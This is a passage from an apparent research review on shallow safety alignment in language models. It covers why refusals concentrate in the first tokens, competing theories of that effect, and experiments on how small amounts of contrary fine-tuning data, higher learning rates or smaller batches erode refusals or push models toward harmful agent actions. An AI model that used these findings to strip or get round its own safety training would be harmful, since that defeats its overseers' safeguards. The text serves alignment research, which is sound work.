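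The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after fine-tuning. Before it, the rates were 1.5% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 1.8% for Gemma-1.1-7B-IT.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2, ordinary SFT | Llama-2, protected opening | Gemma, ordinary SFT | Gemma, protected opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Mathematics problems | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
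| Harmful examples | 88.9 | 4.6 | 81.6 | 1.9 |

The protection reduced performance only slightly on most tasks, though Llama-2's accuracy in mathematics after fine-tuning was 37.4% with it and 41.7% without it. Gemma lost hardly any safety when fine-tuned on harmless data, even without the protection. For Llama-2, the results are strong evidence that the first five tokens largely determine whether the model refuses. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still change the later tokens almost freely, but a model that opens with a refusal rarely reaches them, so the results do not show that the rest of the model stayed safe.

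### Young's explanation: the outcome is already settled

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, derives shallow alignment from the objective of RL from human feedback (RLHF). Training lowers $\lambda E[\text{Harm}(y)]$ plus the KL divergence from the base model. $\text{Harm}(y)$ is a single score between 0 and 1 for the complete answer, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily it counts. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the complete answer, given its first $t$ tokens. Then

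$$\nabla_\theta E[\text{Harm}] = \sum_t E_{y_{<t}}\Big[\text{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The second term in the covariance is the score function, which gives the direction to move the parameters to make the chosen token more likely. A position contributes to the gradient only if the expected harm depends on which token is chosen there.

In one example, each answer has two tokens. The first is "Sure" with probability 0.6 or "Sorry" with probability 0.4, and one parameter sets these probabilities through the sigmoid $\sigma$. Answers that start with "Sure" have a harm of 1, and those that start with "Sorry" have a harm of 0. The score function is 0.4 for "Sure" and -0.6 for "Sorry". Its mean is zero, so its covariance with harm is $0.6 \times 1 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0 \times (-0.6) = 0.24$. The covariance is positive, so training to reduce harm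 makes "Sure" less likely.

After "Sure", the model produces one of two endings with equal probability, and the score function is 0.5 for one and -0.5 for the other. Expected harm is 1 for both endings, so the covariance is $0.5 \times 1 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1 \times (-0.5) = 0$, and training on the harm score does not favor either ending.

Suppose that one of the endings takes back the offer to help and reduces the harm to 0. The covariance after "Sure" becomes 0.25, and because the model says "Sure" 60% of the time, the second position contributes 0.15. Once training has cut "Sure" to 1%, the contribution is 0.0025. The training signal from a later token therefore fades as the model learns to refuse at the start, even where that token could still prevent harm. Qi and colleagues had argued informally that, in RL, a model that always opens with a refusal rarely writes the harmful beginnings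 from which it could learn to recover.

Young defines the harm horizon as the point at which the outcome is settled, and proves that later positions receive no gradient from the harm score. Young also proves that, for small $\lambda$, each position's final divergence from the base model is at most of order $\lambda^2 I_t$, where $I_t$ is the average variance in expected harm due to the token at that position. The second proof treats each position as having its own parameters. A real network uses the same parameters at every position, so training the opening may also change what comes later.

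The theory also suggests why recovery examples work. Young adds a penalty for failing to start a refusal partway through a harmful answer. Beyond the harm horizon, this penalty raises the log-odds of starting a refusal by a fixed amount. If the log-odds rose by 3, a model that would start a refusal 1% of the time at some position would do so about 17% of the time.

### Two other explanations

SFT doesn't score the answer as a whole, since its loss covers every token of the example refusal. Lyu and colleagues attribute shallow alignment under both SFT and DPO to what they call autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a model to continue whatever it has begun. They assume that after some position the base model gives the correct next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$. In SFT, the gradient with respect to the correct token's logit is proportional to one minus that token's probability.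 The gradient is therefore proportional to 0.95 for an opening token with a probability of 5%, and to 0.01 for a later token at 99%. They prove that, under their assumption, the later predictions stay close to the base model's through a limited number of small updates.

They checked the assumption on 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. For the pretrained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, but they describe values of around 0.5 as high, which is well short of certainty. At 0.5, a later token still gets about half the maximum push from training, and a refusal can have hundreds of later tokens. A better defense of the theory may be that these pushes cancel out. If the base model's probabilities already match how often each wording occurs in the refusals, the gradient averages to zero, even when individual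 words are hard to predict.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, attribute the effect to a token's position in the answer. They argue that gradients weaken along an answer because later tokens depend on longer chains of earlier ones, so alignment training begins to change the later part of an answer but never finishes. They treat "base-favored" tokens, which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does, as signs of this incomplete learning. Most of these tokens are punctuation and formatting.

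This explanation is the least convincing. In a transformer, the loss on each token reaches the parameters through the same number of layers, whatever the token's position. Some tokens must also be base-favored wherever two models differ, because each model's probabilities add up to 1. Bach and colleagues found more of these tokens at the start of harmful answers (45) than later (35), the opposite of what we would expect from a measure of unfinished training. They also compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with the instruction-trained version of Llama 3, so part of the difference may come from the change of release.

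Their intervention, which during generation penalized tokens the base model favored, cut harmful continuations in one test from 47.5% to 0.2%, with little change on most tests of general ability. But it also raised the divergence at the first tokens from about 1.8 to 10, so the result cannot show that the later tokens were the ones that needed correcting.

| Account | Why later tokens change little | Main assumption | Where the change should be |
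|---|---|---|---|
| Young | They no longer affect the harm score | One score for the whole answer and a KL penalty | Where the answer becomes harmful or harmless |
| Lyu and colleagues | The base model already predicts them well | The base model is nearly certain after the opening | Where the base model is unsure |
| Bach and colleagues | Gradients weaken along the answer | Position alone reduces the signal | At the start, then fading |

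### When the decision comes later

The accounts make different predictions for a model that assesses a request before deciding whether to answer it. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains models to do this and to state their decision in a particular token. The aligned model diverged from an unaligned one in the same framework across the assessment, and the divergence peaked near the decision token and then faded. This fits Young's account well. It may also fit Lyu and colleagues' account if the base model is unsure of the decision, but a divergence that only declined with position would not peak later. Overwriting the decision could make the reply more or less safe, though training had also made the reply itself somewhat safer.

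Young's conclusion that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment is too strong for preference optimization. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary DPO with a version that introduces the training pairs in stages. Over positions 20 to 100 of unsafe answers, ordinary DPO suppressed the tokens by 3.3 on average across three models, while the staged version suppressed them by 9.0. Models trained with the staged version also recovered better from a harmful beginning.

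The two-token example suggests how DPO can change the probabilities of later tokens. If a rejected answer consists of "Sure" and a particular ending, DPO lowers the probability of that ending after "Sure", even if the model never writes "Sure" itself. These effects would cancel if the rejected answers contained both endings in the model's own proportions and with equal weight, but a fixed dataset may not meet those conditions.

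Deeper alignment is not a complete solution either, because models trained to recover from a harmful beginning may still go wrong later. Lyu and colleagues found that such a model continued a 25-token harmful passage 18.4% of the time when the passage came partway through a refusal, compared with 3.8% when it came first. Training on harmful passages at many positions cut the mid-refusal rate to 2.7%, while the rate for harmful beginnings was 6.5%. Prateek Mittal, a co-author of the original study, says in Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deep alignment is necessary but not sufficient.

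### What the model can still detect deep in an answer

A model that continues a harmful answer may still represent it internally as harmful. To test this, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, took the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn and inserted them at intervals into harmful and harmless answers. They then trained a linear classifier on the model's internal activity at those tokens. It distinguished harmful from harmless answers with over 99.5% accuracy across several model families. The same method was much less accurate when applied to the last word the model had written.

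The markers also changed the model's behavior. Zhang and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B the first 500 tokens of harmful answers from four benchmarks and measured how often each approach stopped the answer.

| Approach | Share of harmful answers stopped |
|---|---|
| Ordinary aligned model | 0% to 1.3% |
| Model trained on recovery examples | 47.0% to 61.3% |
| Markers inserted again, then the model continues | 79.2% to 93.6% |
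| Classifier reads the internal activity at the markers | 99.7% to 100% |

The classifier stayed almost perfect up to 2,500 tokens into an answer. This is hard to explain if alignment training taught the models only to recite a refusal after certain requests, because the markers make Gemma refuse in response to text it would otherwise have continued.

But the markers also create a new start of turn, where alignment training has always had the most effect. The result is therefore compatible with shallow alignment in the narrow sense that refusals begin only at the start of a turn. The behavior the model learned there seems more general than a fixed opening, since it depends on the whole preceding conversation.

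The classifier's accuracy is weaker evidence about alignment training. A model could learn to distinguish harmful from harmless text during pretraining, and classifier results were also nearly perfect for DeepSeek models that seldom refused after the markers. Running the same classifier on models with only pretraining would help show where the representation comes from.

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B on Alpaca. After 50 steps, the version trained on recovery examples refused 10% of the time when it was 100 tokens into a harmful answer, down from 90%. The classifier still stopped more than 99% of such answers after 1,000 steps. Qi and colleagues had found that recovery training made Llama-2 slightly more resistant to harmless fine-tuning, but these results suggest that refusals deep into an answer can be lost as easily as ordinary ones.

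### Protecting a few words throughout the answer

The important tokens could be particular words rather than particular positions. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, compared Qwen2.5-7B with its aligned version on the aligned model's own answers to harmful questions. They averaged the difference in each token's probability over all positions and kept the 50 tokens with the largest increase, including "I", "cannot" and "but".

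Making these tokens more likely throughout an answer cut Qwen2.5-7B's rate of harmful answers from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same with random tokens gave a rate of 35.0%. Completely blocking the 50 tokens raised the rate only to 41.5%. Refusal words are evidently enough to make most answers safe, but the model often avoided harmful answers without them.

When the model was fine-tuned on data that included harmful examples, its confidence in these words fell along with its safety. Wang and colleagues added a KL penalty that keeps the words' relative probabilities near those of the original aligned model at every position of the answer, and mostly doesn't constrain other words. Harmful training text can lower even the original model's confidence in refusal words, so the reference probabilities are partly calculated without the user's prompt. With this penalty, rates of harmful answers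 after fine-tuning ranged from 5.75% to 9.27% on one benchmark and from 13.5% to 29.5% on another, and accuracy on the new tasks was about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning.

This method overlaps with Qi and colleagues' protected opening, because refusal words are most common at the start of a refusal. Protecting the words only after the fifth token would show whether the later positions contribute anything. The choice of words also depends on how much of each answer researchers examine. *SafeSteer* (2026) reports that a method limited to the first token selects only words such as "Sorry", while examining more of the answer adds words from the explanation for refusing.

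### Refusals and other aligned behavior

Reasoning models write out their thinking before the answer, so training can change the reasoning as well as the answer. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used RL to reward such models for identifying harmful intent, keeping both the reasoning and the answer safe, making the two consistent, and offering useful alternatives. After training, divergence from the base model stayed high throughout the response on safety data but low on general data.

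Some of that divergence may come from a new way of writing, since a short round of SFT had first taught the models to assess, justify and refuse in a fixed order. The behavioral results make it less likely that only the style changed. A 7-billion-parameter model's score on a test of safe reasoning rose from 24.6% to 77.9%. The method also worked on a model with 671 billion parameters, so it is hard to attribute shallow alignment to small model size or to RL in general.

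Pretraining may still account for some of the remaining failures. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) studies models that learned from examples to reason about safety before they answer. Their internal states were more like the base model's at the end of unsafe answers than at the end of safe ones. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that alignment training had not changed the models enough in those cases.

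Alignment that reaches deep into an answer can also rest on superficial features of the request. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed a reasoning model through RL for safety. Over roughly the first 40 steps, its safe answers depended more and more on the formatting around the prompt. Over the next 60, it increasingly refused harmless requests that contained sensitive words. After that, rewards were close to their maximum and the training signal became very weak, leaving little pressure to learn to judge the user's intent. The model's reliance on formatting resembles the role of the turn markers in *Any-Depth Alignment*.

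All of these measurements concern harmful requests, where one early choice usually settles whether the answer is acceptable. Other aims of alignment training don't depend on such a choice. The bicycle model can greet a customer, praise the frame and describe the brakes before it mentions the battery's range, and it can then state the range honestly or dishonestly whatever its opening words were. On Young's account, honesty training should change the probabilities most where the model states the range, perhaps 50 tokens into the answer. The evidence for a change confined to the opening therefore applies mainly to training that teaches models to refuse directly, and much less to alignment training in general.

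## Whether order or amount of data decides

The bicycle model can misstate the range anywhere in an answer, so whether its honesty survives later training depends on more than the opening words. Suppose its developer midtrains it on 190 million tokens about honest selling, and the bicycle firm then fine-tunes it on 8,192 sales conversations, 164 of which exaggerate the range. The model should start to exaggerate if the latest training prevails, but those 164 conversations should make almost no difference if the amount of data decides, as in the elasticity theorem.

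### The ship-dispatch experiment

Baines and colleagues ran nearly this test in an invented trading world whose rules no model could have learned in pretraining. An AI clerk there chooses a crew after seeing each crew's skill rating, record of recent work and price.

Under the charter, a crew qualifies for a run if it is skilled enough, has made fewer than three runs that week and has any specialty the run requires. The run goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest runs that year, and three more rules break ties. The charter has no rule about cost. The competing motive is profit, which means choosing the cheapest crew.

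Suppose two crews qualify. One has made four runs this year and charges 300 coins, and the other has made seven and charges 200. Following the charter means choosing the first crew, while seeking profit means choosing the second. If the first crew lowers its price to 150, both motives lead to choosing it. Baines and colleagues could therefore make the motives agree or conflict by changing only the prices.

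They midtrained one copy of each base model on documents about clerks who follow the charter, a second on documents about clerks who maximize profit, and a third, the control, on unrelated text. The documents included memos, manuals and blog posts, and about half worked through a specific decision. Every copy then received the same 100 million tokens of ordinary instruction training.

The last training stage was two passes through 8,192 examples of a clerk choosing a crew. In the neutral version, the charter and profit led to the same choice in every example. In the conflicting version, the clerk's choice went against the midtraining in 164 of the examples. The test used new cases in which the two motives led to different choices, and the charter's crew cost on average about 1.5 times as much as the cheapest.

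The table shows how often models chose the charter's crew. GLM-4.5-Air, the largest, has about 110 billion parameters.

| Model and amount of charter text | Neutral examples | Neutral examples, control | 2% favor profit | 2% favor profit, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, 50 million tokens | 65% | 22% | 9% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 27B, 190 million tokens | 75% | 43% | 5% | 10% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 190 million tokens | 90% | 37% | 13% | 5% |
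| GLM-4.5-Air, 1 billion tokens | 89% | not run | 17% | not run |

With neutral examples, Gemma 3 12B chose the charter's crew more often after more midtraining. It did so 18% of the time after 1 million tokens of charter documents, 39% after 5 million, 49% after 19 million and 65% after 50 million. When 2% of the examples favored profit, the rates for the same four amounts were 7%, 7%, 9% and 9%, no better than the controls. GLM-4.5-Air kept a small part of the effect, but increasing the documents from 190 million tokens to 1 billion raised its rate only from 13% to 17%.

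The reverse case is less one-sided. GLM-4.5-Air with profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after neutral examples and 46% of the time when 2% of the examples favored the charter. It still chose the cheapest crew more often than the charter's crew, which it chose 38% of the time, although Baines and colleagues describe the result as a reversal of the preference. The control chose the charter's crew 77% of the time after the same examples, so the profit documents evidently weakened the examples' effect.

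No other model resisted the way GLM-4.5-Air did. After the same treatment, Gemma 3 27B chose the charter's crew 78% of the time and Gemma 3 12B 67%. Each figure comes from a single training run, and 9% of GLM-4.5-Air's answers in the reverse case were unreadable, so its result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

### Counting the contrary tokens

The paper gives three sizes for the conflicting data: 45,000 tokens in the caption of its first figure, 80,000 in the introduction and 180,000 in an appendix. The examples were 300 to 1,200 tokens long, so 164 of them contain between about 49,000 and 197,000 tokens, which makes 45,000 slightly too low. The other two sizes are possible, and the larger might count both passes over the data.

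All three overstate how much data the model learned from directly. The loss covered only the clerk's reply, which made up about 2% of each example. Over both passes, those replies total between 2,000 and 8,000 tokens.

The 190 million tokens of documents are 47.5 million tokens that the model saw four times. Even so, the documents outnumber the conflicting examples by at least 1,000 to one on the largest of the three counts, so the amount of data alone did not decide the outcome.

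### Why it is not a plain contest of token counts

This result doesn't show that order was decisive, because the conflicting examples, which came last, also showed the exact action that the test measured, in nearly the same format. The charter documents mostly described such actions in prose.

The other 98% of the examples favored neither motive, so nothing in the last stage supported the charter over profit. But those examples still added to the evidence for profit, beyond the 2% that favored it directly. A model that always picks the cheapest crew gets all 8,192 examples right, whereas one that follows the charter gets 164 wrong. Once those 164 rule out the charter, the 8,028 neutral examples become further practice at choosing the cheapest crew.

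Another mixture supports this reading. In it, 80% of the later examples were neutral, 10% favored the charter and 10% favored profit. Most of the effect of the midtraining documents disappeared in both directions, even though the later data favored neither side overall.

In the controls, a small number of demonstrations favoring the charter had about as much effect as 50 million tokens of charter documents, on a test that closely resembled the demonstrations. Training Gemma 3 12B on the documents and then on neutral examples raised its rate of charter choices from 22% to 65%. Without the documents, making 2% of the examples (164) favor the charter raised the rate by the same amount. Combining the documents with these demonstrations raised it to 88%.

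The contrary examples also moved the midtrained model further than the control. With neutral examples, the midtrained GLM-4.5-Air chose the charter's crew about 13 times as often as the cheapest one. When 2% of the examples were profit examples, that ratio fell by a factor of roughly 80, compared with about 12 for the control. This is consistent with unlikely answers producing larger gradients, which also partly explain rebound.

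Some of the charter's influence remained. Baines and colleagues varied how much more the charter's crew cost than the cheapest one. After neutral examples, the midtrained models kept choosing that crew as its price rose. After the 2% of profit examples, they chose it much less often as it became more expensive. The profit examples had apparently taught the models to weigh the price rather than to ignore the charter altogether.

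### When the rest of the late data agrees with midtraining

Midtraining holds up better against conflicting fine-tuning examples if the other fine-tuning examples support it. Baines and colleagues tested this while repeating an earlier experiment, in which other researchers had midtrained models on documents explaining a set of values and then fine-tuned them on answers that followed those values. Baines and colleagues replaced some of the answers with ones that broke the values, and measured how often the models took harmful actions when working as agents.

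| Answers that broke the values | Qwen2.5-32B with midtraining | Qwen2.5-32B without midtraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 44% |
| 2% | 31% | 65% |

The original Qwen2.5-32B model took harmful actions 67% of the time, so without midtraining, making 2% of the answers bad cancelled nearly all the benefit of the good ones. With midtraining, the rate was still well below 67% when 2% of the answers were bad, and returned to that level only when 20% were. A newer model, Qwen3-32B, returned to its original rate of 51% only when 80% of the answers were bad.

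Midtraining had a much larger effect here than in the ship world. The good answers, which made up 98% of the fine-tuning data, reinforced it instead of staying neutral. The test was also further from the fine-tuning examples, so the bad answers demonstrated the tested action less directly. Even so, the 2% of bad answers multiplied the rate of harmful actions by five, so a developer who relies on midtraining would have to check the later data carefully for mistakes.

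### Rules that no later example shows

A model has to rely on midtraining for rules that later examples don't show. In the test with two undemonstrated clauses, all 8,192 examples followed the charter, but none showed the limit of three runs a week or the tie-break in favor of crews that had deferred more often. The charter model and the control both followed the five clauses that the examples did show almost perfectly, so the documents added nothing there.

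The documents raised Gemma 3 27B's rate on the two missing clauses only from 26% to 37%, less than the rise from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air. The late data did not contradict these clauses, so a conflict with later training can't explain the weak effect. No example demonstrated the clauses at the stage where the model learned how to make the choice.

Even the documents seem to have worked partly by demonstration. When Baines and colleagues replaced every document that worked through a decision with a general description of the charter of the same length, Gemma 3 12B's rate after neutral examples was 37% instead of 65%, compared with 22% for the control. Since the amount of text about the charter was unchanged, about two thirds of the effect came from worked examples.

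A second setting gives more support to the idea that the amount of data protects earlier learning. "Python 4" is a fictional version of Python with eight unusual rules. The midtraining documents covered all eight, and the later examples used only four. The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air applied the other four on problems written to require them.

| Python 4 documents in midtraining | Before the coding examples | After 256 examples | After 1,024 examples |
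|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million tokens | 40.6% | 27.7% | 10.5% |
| 200 million tokens | 74.6% | 67.8% | 49.6% |

Five times as much text produced a stronger habit that also faded more slowly. The model trained on the larger amount kept about two thirds of its original rate, and the one trained on the smaller amount kept about a quarter. The rate fell in both models even though the later solutions only lacked occasions to use these rules. In two smaller models, the amounts differed by less than a factor of two, and what remained after 1,024 examples was about the same for both amounts.

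Replacing supervised examples with RL also changed the outcome. Baines and colleagues added the changes from midtraining to a finished assistant, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, and trained it on cases where charter and profit agreed. They report that midtraining increased charter-following by 34% after SFT and by only 8% after RL without written reasoning, though their full results show a 20-point gap for SFT (40% against 20%). The stages came in the same order and neither kind of training favored profit, so something besides order and conflicting data must explain the difference. When the model reasoned first, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew.

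The 2% of profit examples had a similar effect on GLM-4.5-Air, changing its choices of crew but hardly its chat answers. The model applied the charter's rules to unrelated problems, such as choosing between two equally qualified nurses, about as often with those examples as without them.

### Moving a fixed amount of data earlier

Baines and colleagues always put the choice examples last. Feng and colleagues instead varied when the same data appeared in training. They pretrained 135-million-parameter models on about 10 billion tokens of web text, post-trained them on a specialized dataset, and then fine-tuned them on unrelated data. In the main comparison, the specialized data was about music and the later data about chemistry.

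Feng and colleagues split the music text between pretraining and post-training, and the model saw each token once. Let $\lambda$ be the share it saw during pretraining and $1-\lambda$ the share it saw afterwards. With 300 million tokens and a $\lambda$ of 0.25, the model sees 75 million tokens scattered through pretraining and 225 million in post-training. They tested five values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 with datasets of 30, 150 and 300 million tokens.

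Saving all the music text for post-training gave the best predictions immediately after that stage, but moving more of it into pretraining gave better predictions after the chemistry training, at every dataset size.

Feng and colleagues conclude that the best allocation lies between the extremes. Their description of the results does not quite match this conclusion, because they also say that retention improved consistently as $\lambda$ rose, which would make $\lambda = 1$ best for retention. An intermediate value is still the better choice for a developer who cares about performance both before and after further training.

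The retention result is hard to reconcile with a simple recency view. With $\lambda = 0$, the model has just finished a stage devoted to music when the chemistry training begins. With $\lambda = 1$, the model has had no such stage, and music made up at most about 3% of its training data, yet it did better on music after the chemistry training.

In a related experiment, post-training continued until the loss stopped improving, regardless of what the model had seen before. Models with and without early exposure then had nearly the same loss on music text, but those with early exposure forgot less during the chemistry training. The total amount of music text was no longer fixed, so extra data could explain some of the difference in forgetting. The experiment still shows that early exposure need not reduce immediate performance if there is enough data or time for post-training.

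Early exposure also helped when the specialized data consisted of instructions and answers, which is closer to alignment training than music is. But with 1 billion parameters, it noticeably improved the balance between keeping the old skill and learning the new one only on a newer collection that includes conversations about safety, and not on an older instruction dataset. All of these experiments measured loss on text, so they don't show whether a model would still refuse a request or tell a customer the truth.

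Feng and colleagues cite other researchers who found that mixing specialized data into pretraining can improve even the immediate result. Their models saw the data in pretraining without seeing less of it in fine-tuning. But a model that sees a small dataset repeatedly during long pretraining starts to memorize it and predicts new text of the same kind less well. Introducing the dataset towards the end of pretraining can then work better than repeating it from the beginning.

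### Why early data may last longer

Feng and colleagues explain their result with a network simple enough to analyze exactly, which multiplies its input by two matrices in sequence. They assume that pretraining, post-training and later fine-tuning all use the same directions in the data, which they call features, and differ only in how strongly each feature should count.

For a single feature, the network's strength is a product $ab$, with one factor from each matrix. If the right strength is $t$, the loss is $(ab-t)^2$, and its gradients are

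$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = 2b(ab-t), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = 2a(ab-t)$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both zero, both gradients are zero, so training cannot start building the feature, however wrong the output is. If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.1 and $t$ is 1, each gradient is about -0.2, so both factors grow.

Some features matter only for the specialized data. A model pretrained on web text alone never develops them, and post-training can't create them from scratch. Post-training can only adjust features that general text also uses, and later fine-tuning destroys that adjustment because it changes the same features. A model that saw some specialized data early has separate features for it. The later data never activates those features, so its gradients don't change them.

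A small share of early data can be enough for a specialized feature to develop during pretraining if the strength $\beta$ that the feature should have is large. When the early data makes up a share $\alpha$ of pretraining, the feature's effective strength during pretraining is $\alpha\beta$, and the feature develops if this product is above a threshold.

Features in a real network are rarely at exactly zero, so the contrast is probably less sharp than in the theory. Results from a larger model fit the general idea. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2-7B, already trained to follow instructions, on 52 million tokens about chemistry, then measured how much worse it predicted 50,000 answers from its earlier SFT data. Its predictions worsened much less on answers that the base model had already predicted well. Among answers that the model predicted equally well after SFT, it forgot these about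 a quarter as much as the others.

This is a correlation, since nobody varied OLMo-2's pretraining data. It suggests that the effects of post-training last longest where pretraining already supports them. If the bicycle model's honest answers resemble plain product reviews in its pretraining data, they may survive unrelated training better than answers in a style the developer invented.

### Unrelated and opposing later data

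The two experiments test early data against different kinds of later data, which could explain why their results seem to conflict. In the music experiment, the later data is about a different subject, and the theory explains why training on it would leave separate features intact. In the ship world, the profit examples use the same features that determine which crew to send. The theory gives no reason to expect protection in that case, and Baines and colleagues found very little.

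The effect of early data can also survive direct training on bad examples if the data gives the model a reason to treat those examples as a special case. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) midtrained a 120-billion-parameter base model on 300 million tokens of documents about a special mode, marked by an invented token. According to the documents, AIs may misbehave in this mode but behave well outside it. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on about 18,000 conversations full of risky advice, with a system prompt placing it in that mode.

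Outside the mode, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model with the same prompts but no such documents. On six broader tests of misalignment, the average rates were 17% and 41%. Every late example showed bad behavior, but the midtraining changed what the model generalized from it. The charter documents did the same when the choice examples were neutral.

However, this did not require such a large amount of text. O'Brien and colleagues got even less risky advice, and similar results on the broader tests, by telling the model during fine-tuning that it was an assistant that gives harmful advice, then leaving that instruction out afterwards. The benefit of midtraining also did not reliably carry over to models of 30 billion and 550 billion parameters from the same family.

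Within the early stages, timing can even make up for a smaller amount of data, as it did for the late aligned documents in the experiments by Tice and colleagues. Brazilek and Tidmarsh conclude from that result that late placement is somewhat less effective. This is true of the final rates, but it ignores that the late documents contained one-eleventh as many tokens.

A large early dataset mainly gives a developer three things: knowledge that the model can still state, influence over how it interprets later examples that fit several motives, and slower forgetting during unrelated training. Late data improves performance on the task it demonstrates, often with very few examples. Repeating the ship experiment with the 164 profit examples first and the charter documents afterwards would separate the effect of coming last from the effect of direct demonstration. If the model then followed the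 charter, order would explain more of the original result. If it still chose the cheapest crew, the direct examples would have prevailed without coming last.

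## Whether the size of the updates decides

Examples that the model finds unlikely move its parameters further than familiar ones do, so the order of two training stages and the amount of data in each do not determine how far the parameters move. Some researchers therefore explain the loss of safety by the size and direction of the later updates. By this explanation, the bicycle model would stay honest if its sales training moved the parameters only slightly, or in directions that do not affect its honesty.

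### A model with one parameter

An invented example shows how much the size of the updates can explain. Suppose a single number $z$ sets the probability that a model refuses a harmful request, through the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. With a step size of 0.5, one training example changes $z$ as follows:

$$\text{refusal: } z \to z + 0.5\,(1-\sigma(z)), \qquad \text{compliance: } z \to z - 0.5\,\sigma(z)$$

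At $z = 4$ the model refuses 98.2% of the time. Another refusal example raises $z$ by 0.009, because refusal is already very likely, but a compliance example lowers $z$ by 0.49. Starting from $z = 0$, it takes about $2(Z + e^{Z} - 1)$ refusal examples to reach a value $Z$, and about $2(Z + 1 - e^{-Z})$ compliance examples to return to $0$.

| Value of $z$ reached | Probability of refusal | Refusal examples to get there | Compliance examples to return to 50% |
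|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.2% | About 115 | About 10 |
| 8 | 99.97% | About 6,000 | About 18 |

Removing the behavior takes far fewer examples than installing it, even though nothing in this model represents pretraining. The loss function alone can therefore produce the imbalance that Ji and colleagues attribute to elasticity. But the model doesn't explain their finding that more safety training reduced the number of unsafe examples needed to restore unsafe behavior. Here, more thorough training raises the number of examples needed to undo it from 10 to 18.

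Halving the step size doubles every count in the last two columns. A low learning rate in later fine-tuning therefore delays the loss of a behavior without preventing it.

The imbalance also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates. The example uses plain gradient descent, but most fine-tuning uses Adam or its variant AdamW, both of which divide each parameter's gradient by a running measure of its recent size. A long series of tiny gradients can still produce full-sized steps, so most of the imbalance would disappear if the model had only one parameter. In a real model, many examples share the same parameters, and examples to which the model assigns low probability dominate the average gradient, so some of the imbalance probably remains.

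### Learning rate and batch size

The simplest test with a real model changes only the training settings. Qi and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-2 on Alpaca with the official settings, a learning rate of 0.00002 and batches of 128 examples, which gave a harmfulness rate of 16.1%. They then tried a learning rate of 0.00005 and batches of 16, 32 and 64. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the model more harmful. The data and its place in the training sequence stayed the same, so neither order nor amount can explain the differences.

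Qi and colleagues suggest that larger and less stable updates moved the model further from its safety training. Smaller batches also mean more updates, since one pass through the data in batches of 16 makes eight times as many updates as one in batches of 128. With AdamW, combining the smallest batch with the higher learning rate could move the parameters up to 20 times as far.

More updates do not always make a model more harmful. Extra passes over Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate, but when Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on Dolly and Alpaca for five epochs, harmfulness either kept rising or levelled off after an initial increase. A second pass over the same examples may change the parameters less, or in a different direction, than an equal number of new examples would.

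In the *DataRx* experiments, the models lost more safety at a learning rate of 0.0002 than at the more cautious 0.00002, but they also usually became more accurate at their tasks. Zhang and colleagues point out that a well-meaning user might therefore choose the higher rate. They suspect that earlier studies underestimated the risk of task-specific fine-tuning because those studies used cautious learning rates and models that were safer to begin with.

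The gain in accuracy also complicates the comparison, since a model trained at a low learning rate may stay safe partly because it has learned less. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that researchers should set a capability goal and compare models' safety once they reach it. For the bicycle firm, this would mean measuring the model's honesty once it sells well, instead of after one epoch at a particular learning rate.

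### Training on the model's own answers

Another way to shrink the updates is to train a model on answers it would have given anyway. If the answers are sampled from the model's own probabilities, the gradients average to zero, so training doesn't move the parameters in any consistent direction.

Fraser and colleagues came close to this condition with Llama-3.2-1B. They had the model answer 14,624 questions from each of Dolly and Alpaca, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. They compared the results with those from fine-tuning on the original answers, using five random seeds in each case.

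The models trained on their own answers were far less harmful. With the Dolly questions, safety improved after one epoch, though it ended slightly below its original level. The questions, the number of examples and the training method were the same, so fine-tuning itself did not cause most of the damage. Fraser and colleagues conclude that new content or formatting in the answers caused it. They describe the original answers as human-written, but an OpenAI model wrote those in Alpaca. The damage probably depends on how unfamiliar an answer is to the model being trained, not on whether a person wrote it.

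This control does not isolate the size of the updates, because a model's own answers also preserve its usual style, including how it opens a reply. The answers could also contain refusals that act as safety examples, though probably few, because the researchers used versions of the datasets without safety-related questions. Comparing familiar and unfamiliar answers that produce equally large gradients would separate the effect of update size from these other effects.

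Results also vary by chance between runs with identical settings. After four epochs on the original Dolly answers, the Llama model fulfilled 73% to 82% of harmful requests, depending on the random seed.

### Choosing examples by the size of their gradients

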